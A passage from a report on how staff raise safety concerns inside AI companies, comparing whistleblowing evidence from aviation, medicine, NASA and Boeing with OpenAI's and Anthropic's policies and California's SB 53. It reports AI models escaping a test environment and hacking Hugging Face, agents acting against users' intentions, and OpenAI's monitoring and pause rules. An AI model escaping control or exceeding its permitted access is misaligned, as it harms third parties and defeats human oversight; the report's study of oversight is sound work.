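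The case partly supports the objection. The same software led to both a safety concern and a fraud charge, and an employee who knew about both could hardly have reported one without the other. But the charge was about what Boeing told the FAA, and prosecutors did not have to show that the design was unsafe. If the pilots had told the FAA everything, there would have been no fraud, but the system would still have been dangerous because it depended on one sensor. The engineer who asked about the sensor needed a good answer from colleagues, but someone who knew about the deception needed a way to tell the regulator.

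The fraud was also hard to prove in court. A jury acquitted one of the pilots in 2022. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken its agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In November 2025 he dismissed the charge at the government's request, so no jury decided whether the company was guilty.

A concern can also become whistleblowing when nobody acts on it, even if there was no deception. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, emailed the head of the 737 program. He wrote that tired workers under schedule pressure were making mistakes, and he recommended stopping the production line. Boeing kept it running. After the crash he wrote to the chief executive and the board, then to federal agencies, and in December 2019 he testified before Congress. Investigators attributed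 the crashes mainly to MCAS, so he may have been right about the factory without foreseeing their cause.

Blenkinsopp and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to blow the whistle only after exhausting other routes, so Pierson's path is probably typical of people who take concerns outside their organization. This does not mean that most ignored concerns are taken outside. In the Ethics Resource Center's survey, 29 percent of those who went outside said that their company had not acted, and 36 percent that it had acted but left them dissatisfied. People could give several reasons, so between 36 and 65 percent gave at least one of these two. Since only 20 percent of reporters went outside, those who did so after a disappointing response made up between 7 and 13 percent of all reporters.

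The survey report does not give the share of reporters who were disappointed by the response but did not report outside the company. If, hypothetically, 40 percent of all reporters had received a poor response, between 18 and 33 percent of those would have gone outside. The rest would have given up or kept trying within the company. Blenkinsopp and colleagues suspect that defensive managers likewise drive some nurses to report externally, but probably more often leave them silent.

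An organization can keep the two routes separate, as OpenAI does with its tracks for misconduct and safety, but it needs a way to move cases between them. An engineer may begin by disagreeing about a test result and later find that a manager removed it from the report to the regulator. Retaliation can also turn an honest disagreement about risk into a complaint about how a manager treated an employee, while the original hazard may still be there. Of those in the survey who went outside the company, 40 percent said that someone had retaliated against them after their first internal report.

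## Safety concerns inside AI companies: the record so far

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how people speak up inside AI companies. The evidence consists of a few company policies, a California law, incident reports that companies wrote about themselves, some disputed dismissals, and the views of staff who volunteered them. This material shows what companies have promised and what people did in a few cases, but it can't show how many employees have withheld a safety concern or how often managers act on the concerns they hear.

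### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was the first major AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. It did so in October 2024, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a few months after insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require them to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports.

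OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct is mainly a breach of the law or company policy. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so it can cover a danger that breaks no rule.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
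| Where should staff raise it? | Wherever they feel most comfortable, such as with a manager, HR or the legal team | Often in ordinary work discussions, but at any time with the Compliance team or through an anonymous "Integrity Line" |
| What does the company try to establish? | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with enough information |
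| How does it do this? | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts |
| How long does it take? | OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | OpenAI sets no deadline |
| Which board committee may hear about it? | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI states that the safety review is "not considered a formal investigation". One advantage is that a researcher who thinks a safeguard is too weak can say so without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

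The drawback is that a review can end with the danger still there. If an engineer warns that a safety test misses a harmful behavior, but the executives in charge already know this and have decided to release the model anyway, the reviewers could truthfully conclude that the right people had decided with enough information. OpenAI warns staff that not every concern may be resolved to their complete satisfaction, and it does not promise them written reasons or an appeal. The review should work better when senior people don't know about a problem, because Compliance can take it to them, to an internal group of safety leaders or to the board committee.

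The two categories also overlap. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but its examples of safety concerns include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. An employee who notices that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did it on purpose, and so can't tell whether a report will lead to an investigation.

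OpenAI expects managers to listen thoughtfully and pass concerns on promptly. It also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, and tells them that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for ordinary disputes, but someone already unsure whether to pursue a concern might take it as a reason not to.

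Staff may go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) added that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit people from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. OpenAI does not list journalists or outside researchers among the authorities. In the European Union, the law can protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

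### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a narrower whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns about AI companies, had campaigned for companies to publish such policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public commitments on safeguards for its models. Anthropic says that other policies, which it had not published, cover other kinds of wrongdoing.

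Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Anthropic also promised to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews.

OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is broader than Anthropic's published one. Anthropic's published procedure doesn't clearly cover an employee who discovers a danger that the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention, though an unpublished policy may. Bullock and Arnold's objection to protecting only reports of broken company rules applies here too. But an alleged breach of a written commitment is easier to check than a disagreement about risk.

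Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Its staff come under Google's Code of Conduct, which lists ways to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation against employees and the extended workforce. Google gave the institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, more details about how it investigates reports and how long this takes. In the institute's related survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said they protect people who report in good faith without being certain that a violation occurred.

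In December 2025, AIWI found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published none or only fragments of their policies. No AI company regularly published how many people used its channels or what happened to them afterward, although Anthropic had informally shared some usage data with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign.

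Without such figures, nobody outside can tell whether the channels are safe to use. AIWI cites data from the American securities regulator for comparison. About 75 percent of people with successful cases had first reported inside their company, and 95 percent of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would be

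(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not. The figures come from different groups, so this is only a rough indication. It is also what one would expect if employers retaliate mainly when they know who made a report, in which case a channel that keeps people anonymous would remove much of the extra risk.

### What SB 53 protects and requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and have further duties.

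California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking also covers reports of SB 53 violations. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so employees can be protected when they report either. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, describes this as one of the law's main advances.

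Protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law is narrower. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) limits it to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of the following:

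- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing even without the report.

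Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month, they must update the person who made a report on the investigation and what the company has done. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. OpenAI's published policy does not mention monthly updates on safety concerns, though another company procedure may cover them.

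LawAI identifies several gaps in SB 53. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. OpenAI's policy does cover them, but an employer's promise may be hard to enforce in court. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other violations, so a lawsuit by the employee is probably the stronger deterrent. LawAI also points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count as catastrophic.

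The high threshold is a particular problem for early warnings. An employee who sees a model get around a minor restriction may think this could lead to something much worse, but would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people were in danger. To use the internal channel, a covered employee only needs to believe in good faith that the danger exists. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

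In the decision rule, SB 53 mainly lowers *C*, what a person stands to lose by speaking up. It does less to raise *p*, the chance that someone heeds the warning. The reports to directors may help, but the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in a danger that breaks no law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. This will be the first official count, and it will be as ambiguous as any other count of reports.

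### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives a short account of what its own staff had noticed:

- In late May, an internal team saw signs that models were getting around their restrictions.
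- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after a related system failure, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders responsible for the response did not know what the team had seen in May. Responders fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

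The models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", and admitted to weaknesses in how it had escalated early signs.

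The published account doesn't show that this was a case of safety silence or of poor listening. OpenAI does not say whether the team in May told anyone else, or whether its members thought they had seen anything dangerous. Information could have been lost between teams without anyone deciding to keep quiet or ignore it.

The decision on 27 June is better documented, because staff received an alert, investigated it and chose to let the test continue. It probably looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The test was supposed to make models attack software, so some alarming activity was normal. OpenAI also says models commonly cheat on their tasks, and people who have seen many harmless cases may find it hard to recognize a dangerous one. But OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell whether they had grown used to such behavior, misunderstood it, or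 felt pressure to keep the test running.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published an independent report on the incident, but they were investigating the models' behavior. Legal inquiries may reveal more about the employees. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

### The 30-minute rule

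After the incident, OpenAI expanded its use of software that scans a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehavior. The most serious findings now trigger a page to security and research staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June, staff seem to have let the test continue because they saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a test stops unless responders can show that the alert is wrong. The rule also makes stopping less of a personal decision, since a junior engineer who halts an expensive test can point to the clock.

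The drawback of the rule is unnecessary pauses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI receives 100 severe alerts in a year, five of them real, and that responders can clear 70 of the 95 false ones within half an hour. There would be 30 pauses, 25 of them unnecessary. If researchers came to resent the interruptions, responders might feel pressure to declare alerts false too quickly, and the rule would then provide very little protection.

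OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is a favorable test, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert might not have been enough, since staff had received one on 27 June, so the duty to pause seems the more important change.

The 30-minute rule applies to alerts from monitoring software. Employees who notice something odd rely on a broader set of rules that OpenAI announced in August. These are supposed to define which behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. If they work as described, a team that saw what the May team saw would no longer have to decide for itself whether to report it. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

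### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures.

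The three gave their side on 8 October in a four-page letter and separate posts. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) summarizes what each said about the reasons OpenAI had given:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job.
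- Balesni said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.
- Wang said that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for her work and had asked the IT department to remove it afterward, but it had not done so.

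Balesni called the official reasons a pretext and said the three were dismissed for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In the letter, they denied leaking concerns to The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also wrote that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators.

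OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. It told NPR that each researcher had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. In an internal memo OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

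As of 9 October, OpenAI had not disclosed the specific violations. Nobody outside the company could check what information the three had handled, whom they had shared it with or what they had permission to share. METR declined to comment. It is unclear whether any of the three had used the Raising Concerns Policy.

Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose ten employees had broken the same rule on sharing documents, and the company had dismissed only the three most outspoken. It could then point to real violations, and the three could still reasonably say they lost their jobs for speaking up. To find out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other people who did similar things, which neither side has made public.

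SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is right. It protects covered employees who disclose serious dangers or violations to the government, a superior or certain colleagues, and METR, an outside evaluator, is none of these. Employees who talk to METR may therefore be protected only if the company permits it, and Korbak and OpenAI seem to disagree about what OpenAI's permission covered.

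The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is correct. Employees who don't know what the three did can't be sure they won't do the same, and may decide to say less to outside evaluators. OpenAI may have good legal or privacy reasons for not giving details, but its silence makes it harder to reassure the people who remain.

### What staff say

In July 2025, AIWI reported that many of the current and former staff it interviewed did not know about, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that a person who used the official channels would face subtle consequences but probably not lose their job. These worries resemble the reasons that hospital and airline staff give for staying silent.

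AIWI did not say in its summary how many people it interviewed or how it found them. It said that every insider it spoke to wanted companies to publish their policies. Such complete agreement suggests a one-sided sample, since people who talk to an organization that supports whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues.

In 2026, AIWI opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, which channels they use and how their company evaluates concerns. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published results.

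Anyone who works at one of the six companies can take the survey. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by controlling how people reach it, asking questions that only insiders could answer, and removing contradictory responses. All questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI says it will not rank companies. It promises to collect no metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which may deter the most cautious employees.

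A volunteer survey of this kind can identify obstacles, but it can't give a reliable rate of silence. Suppose that 10 percent of staff have withheld a safety concern and that they are four times as likely as their colleagues to answer. Their share of the respondents would be

(0.10 × 4) / (0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.31

or about three times the true figure. The bias could also run the other way, if the people who are most afraid to speak at work are also afraid of the survey.

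AIWI has also collected public cases. By March 2026 it had studied six named whistleblowers and found that most had first raised their concern internally. In 2024, for example, Shane Jones told regulators and the public that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and harmful pictures, after first trying internally. Microsoft changed the product, and AIWI lists him as still working there. All six cases had some effect on the company, but they are weak evidence about a typical concern, because cases that change nothing are less likely to become known. AIWI found another 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

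In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter (Fortune, 2026). According to NPR, the letter called for slower development of the most advanced systems. It is good evidence that worry about AI is common among the people who build it, but weaker evidence that they would raise a specific hazard at work. Signing with 1,300 others is probably easier than telling one's own manager to stop a test.

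## What transfers to AI companies

There is no controlled study of speaking up inside an AI company, so the best evidence comes from other fields. How well it transfers depends on how similar the workplaces are. The table compares them on eight conditions that probably affect whether people speak up and whether anyone listens. The entries are generalizations, and those for AI companies rest on the least evidence.

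| | Cockpits | Operating rooms | NASA programs | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker share the danger? | Yes | No | Engineers do not | Rarely, except in a very large disaster |
| Time to decide | Seconds to an hour | Minutes | Hours to weeks | Usually days or weeks, but minutes if an agent is misbehaving |
| Agreed limits | Many, such as fuel and altitude | Many, such as drug doses | Some, but none for cold O-rings | Few, mostly written by the companies |
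| Near misses | Common, with a reporting system | Common, unevenly reported | Common, and sometimes accepted as normal | Common in tests, with few published |
| Speed of feedback | Often seconds | Minutes to days | One flight | Minutes to years |
| Professional license | Yes | Yes for doctors and nurses | Not for most engineers | No |
| Outside investigator | Permanent agencies | Varies by country | Special boards after disasters | Mostly by invitation |
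| Commercial pressure | Delays and fuel costs | Full operating lists | Launch dates and contracts | Competing releases and huge investments |

### How AI companies compare

Pilots have an unusually strong reason to speak up, which is fear of their own death. Noort and colleagues expected airline crews to raise more concerns than people in other studies for this reason. An AI company is more like a hospital or NASA in this respect, because few of its staff fear for their own lives when a test goes wrong, even if they think AI could eventually kill everyone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its safety methods, put the chance of that above 10 percent within a decade. But a danger that may be years away is easier to put off discussing than a stall warning.

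AI staff usually have longer to object than a first officer does. In the Hugging Face incident, about six weeks passed between the first signs and the break-in. Staff had much less time to object once the agents were inside. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. At that rate, they could take another 150 while an employee spent half an hour finding someone with the authority to stop them.

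An anesthetist can point to an oxygen reading that everyone in the room agrees is too low. AI companies' safety frameworks name dangerous capabilities, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that they often left unclear which test result should trigger a halt. By comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Without a limit like this, an engineer has to argue about what the limit is as well as whether the model has exceeded it.

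AI companies have had many near misses. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found four cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. AI companies could use records like these to compare incidents that ended badly with those that didn't. Aviation researchers have struggled to make this comparison for crew conversations, because cockpit voice recorders overwrite the conversations from ordinary flights. But the AI records show what models did, and would rarely include a conversation between an engineer and a manager.

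AI companies get feedback quickly when a model crashes a server, but slowly when a released model helps someone do harm months later. If managers overrule an employee's warning about misuse, the employee may never learn whether the warning was right.

AI researchers also have no license to lose. The risk of losing a license gives a pilot or doctor a personal reason to refuse a dangerous order, and a regulator outside the company may back the refusal. But a license doesn't guarantee courage. One of the Ontario residents took comfort in thinking that the regulator would not blame a trainee.

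Commercial pressure on AI companies is at least as strong as it was at Thiokol. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. But companies sometimes act against that pressure. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models to improve security, and accepted significant costs and delays.

### Findings that probably transfer

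**Poor listening discourages later warnings.** This effect depends only on people remembering what happened last time. In the Swiss experiment, oncology staff, who were not in danger themselves, became less willing to speak up when an earlier discussion had changed nothing. The effect could be stronger in an AI company than in a cockpit, because researchers deal with the same managers for months while airline crews often fly with strangers.

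**Signals get lost between teams.** AI companies divide work as NASA does, so one group sees something odd while another has the information that would show why it matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a United Nations panel's finding that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Encouraging those engineers to be braver would have helped little if they did not know they had seen a serious hazard.

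**The burden of proof shifts to the objector.** This happened at NASA when the evidence was inconclusive and a delay was costly. Both conditions are normal before an AI release, and a shortage of agreed limits makes the shift easier. One remedy is to require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to present one before each major stage of development, but concedes that nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A company that applied the rule strictly would sometimes have to stop development, so its managers would have a strong incentive to accept an inadequate safety case.

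No published record of a release meeting shows how often any of this happens at AI companies. The findings may still apply there because the same causes are present.

### Findings that may not transfer

**Rates of silence from simulations.** In the second study in *Walking the Plank*, 16 of the 28 participants who were worried about the plank said nothing. That is 57 percent, with a margin of error from 38 to 76 percent. The participants had a few minutes to speak up about a simple hazard, and their careers weren't at stake. An employee at an AI company has more time and several channels for raising concerns, which should make speaking up easier, but could also lose their job. Nobody knows the combined effect of these differences, so the figure can't be used even as a rough estimate of how many employees at AI companies would stay silent.

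**Scripted challenges.** CUS and the two-challenge rule are designed for situations where the listener can act at once. A dispute over whether to release a model may last weeks and involve several teams, and saying "this is a safety issue" would only start it. Scripts could still help on-call staff watching an agent misbehave, as long as the person they call has learned the same script.

**National power distance** had a small effect even in cockpits, where researchers measured it by the airline's country. AI companies recruit from many countries, and a junior researcher may know more about a particular model than the director. Comparing American and Chinese companies would also mix up the effects of culture with those of law and politics. Staff members' acceptance of unequal authority could still matter within a company, but researchers would have to measure it there.

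### Are AI safety staff like the Challenger engineers?

A safety researcher testing a new AI model is in a position close to Boisjoly's in several ways. Boisjoly was an expert with incomplete data, and he had to extrapolate because the forecast was far colder than any previous launch. The researcher also has to extrapolate, because the model may have abilities that no earlier one had. Both face a date that other people have already planned around. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, concludes from Challenger that permission to dissent is not enough. It argues that an objection changes the outcome only if the organization has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive.

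However, many AI companies value open argument. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he kept his job. A Thiokol engineer who said something similar in public about the booster in 1985 would probably have lost his. AI researchers can also change employers easily, whereas Boisjoly's specialty was useful to very few companies. Jacob Coxon, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In the decision rule, these differences lower *C*, the personal cost of speaking.

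They do much less to raise *p*, the chance of being heeded. Boisjoly spoke openly to his managers, and they overruled him. Talking freely about the risks of AI in general is also safer than opposing a colleague's upcoming release, and the disputed dismissals at OpenAI may have made staff more careful about what they say and to whom. Being able to leave easily can even weaken internal dissent. Hirschman, whose work on declining organizations started the study of employee voice, thought it gave people less reason to stay and argue. The company also loses someone who understood the problem when a critic resigns.

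More reassuringly, a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, whereas nobody could recall Challenger after ignition. An overruled researcher may therefore get a second chance, unless the model has already done irreversible harm or someone has copied it. The Challenger comparison seems useful for understanding how managers treat inconclusive evidence near a deadline, but not for judging how frightened AI staff are.

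### Confidential incident reporting

Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to help companies share information about risks. They cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), although NASA is a government agency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also uses ASRS as an example of confidential reporting.

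Aviation offers good evidence that a safety reporting system can collect millions of reports and correct specific hazards, such as misleading charts, but much weaker evidence about how many accidents the reports prevent.

The incentive to report would have to change. Pilots report partly because the FAA will then waive some penalties. An AI researcher is more likely to fear being fired or sued over trade secrets. A safety agency can't waive those threats on an employer's behalf, so a law would have to restrict what the company can do. European aviation already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, protects reporters from punishment, and removes identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, suggests a similar approach for reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. The duty to report those incidents falls on companies,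 though, so an employee who disagrees with the company's account would still need a separate channel.

Confidentiality would also be harder to protect. The same kind of mistake can happen on thousands of flights, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an unusual incident could identify both the company and the person who reported it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough to contain many reports. With so few companies, a category might have to be so broad that readers would learn very little from it.

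The system would need to cover near misses. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points to nuclear power, where reportable incidents include events that could have caused a fault in a backup cooling system, even if they did not. Rules that cover only released products would miss many incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking.

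Somebody also has to act on the reports. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for protecting trade secrets, passing on information and responding to it. They expect important warnings to go unused without those procedures.

### Formal dissent

Hastings-Woodhouse's report plans for a single AI project run by the US government, but much of its design would also suit a company. For technical disputes, the report recommends channels that have to resolve a disagreement over those that only inform leaders of it. Its model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process, in which a panel of three reviews the case and the dissenter can appeal. Ideally, the panelists have relevant expertise and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command.

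The proposal also lets a surrogate argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous. Unlike an anonymous note, a surrogate can answer technical objections. In a small research team, though, colleagues may guess from the content of the concern who raised it.

Hospitals, aviation and engineering provide better evidence that a formal dissent process is needed than that it works. Challenger and Columbia show what can happen when a safety dispute stops at the wrong level of an organization, but no trial shows that formal dissent prevents accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels. An AI company would also have to set the panel's deadline before release, or millions of people might already be using the model when the panel rules. Panelists who own company shares would have a financial interest in the ruling, so some panelists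 should probably come from outside the company.

Appointing an official critic is easier but probably worse. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not authentic or others saw it as a procedural exercise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety documents of 12 AI companies and found that their commitments to a culture of speaking up varied widely. On risk culture more generally, eight of the 12 scored 10 percent or less. The scores are based on documents, so a company with good habits but little written policy would score poorly.

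### Authority to halt a run

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting even junior technical staff stop a training run by contacting one designated person. The employee would have about an hour to justify the halt, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. One precedent is Toyota, where any production worker can pull a cord to stop the line. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite another, the poll before a rocket launch, in which a single "no-go" holds the countdown.

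The cockpit evidence supports letting anyone halt a training run, because the US Airways crew who refused to take off in fog did not need to persuade the controller first. A training run is also easier to stop than an aircraft, since engineers can save their progress and resume. The main drawbacks are delay and possible sabotage. If 500 people had this authority and each halted a run unnecessarily once every five years (both numbers are invented), there would be 100 false alarms a year. The company would lose about 1 percent of its running time if each lasted an hour, and 27 percent if each lasted a day. It therefore seems sensible to let anyone start a short pause but require approval to extend it.

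At California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a process hazard, but the qualified operator in charge gives the order (*The Law of Stop*, 2026). This limits needless shutdowns, but the operator can still refuse the recommendation.

Authority is also useless if nobody recognizes the danger. *The Law of Stop* describes a 2014 leak at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, where control room staff misinterpreted several alarms and four workers died. OpenAI wants software to eventually shut down severe cases automatically. This would remove the need for a brave employee, but only for hazards the software can detect. Staff may discover other hazards by chance, which is one reason *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives for encouraging people at AI companies to speak up.

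A company could also grant this authority but quietly discourage its use. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want companies to show that someone has used or tested the stop under independent observation. They also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. That count would measure listening more directly than most statistics that hospitals and airlines publish.

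### Independent investigation

METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

Accident inquiries are strong evidence that outsiders with wide access can establish facts an organization has missed. The Columbia board traced three requests for photographs that the managers had never connected. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, argues for keeping investigators separate from both operators and regulators, as aviation does, because otherwise companies may suppress reports or regulators may politicize them. A regulator investigating an accident may also have to admit that its own rules contributed to it.

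The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident was much narrower. According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), two of its staff and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They focused mostly on the models' behavior between 7 and 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope. They therefore could not explain why staff let a test continue in June.

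Someone investigating an AI incident could run the same model again to see whether it repeats the behavior, an advantage that air accident investigators lack. It would be harder to find experts who know these systems well and have no ties to the companies that build them. Investigators would also need a legal right to preserve records and question employees, and employees who answer candidly would need protection. European rules leave much of this to the companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that providers must investigate their own incidents, but that no specific rule requires providers of AI systems to report what they find.
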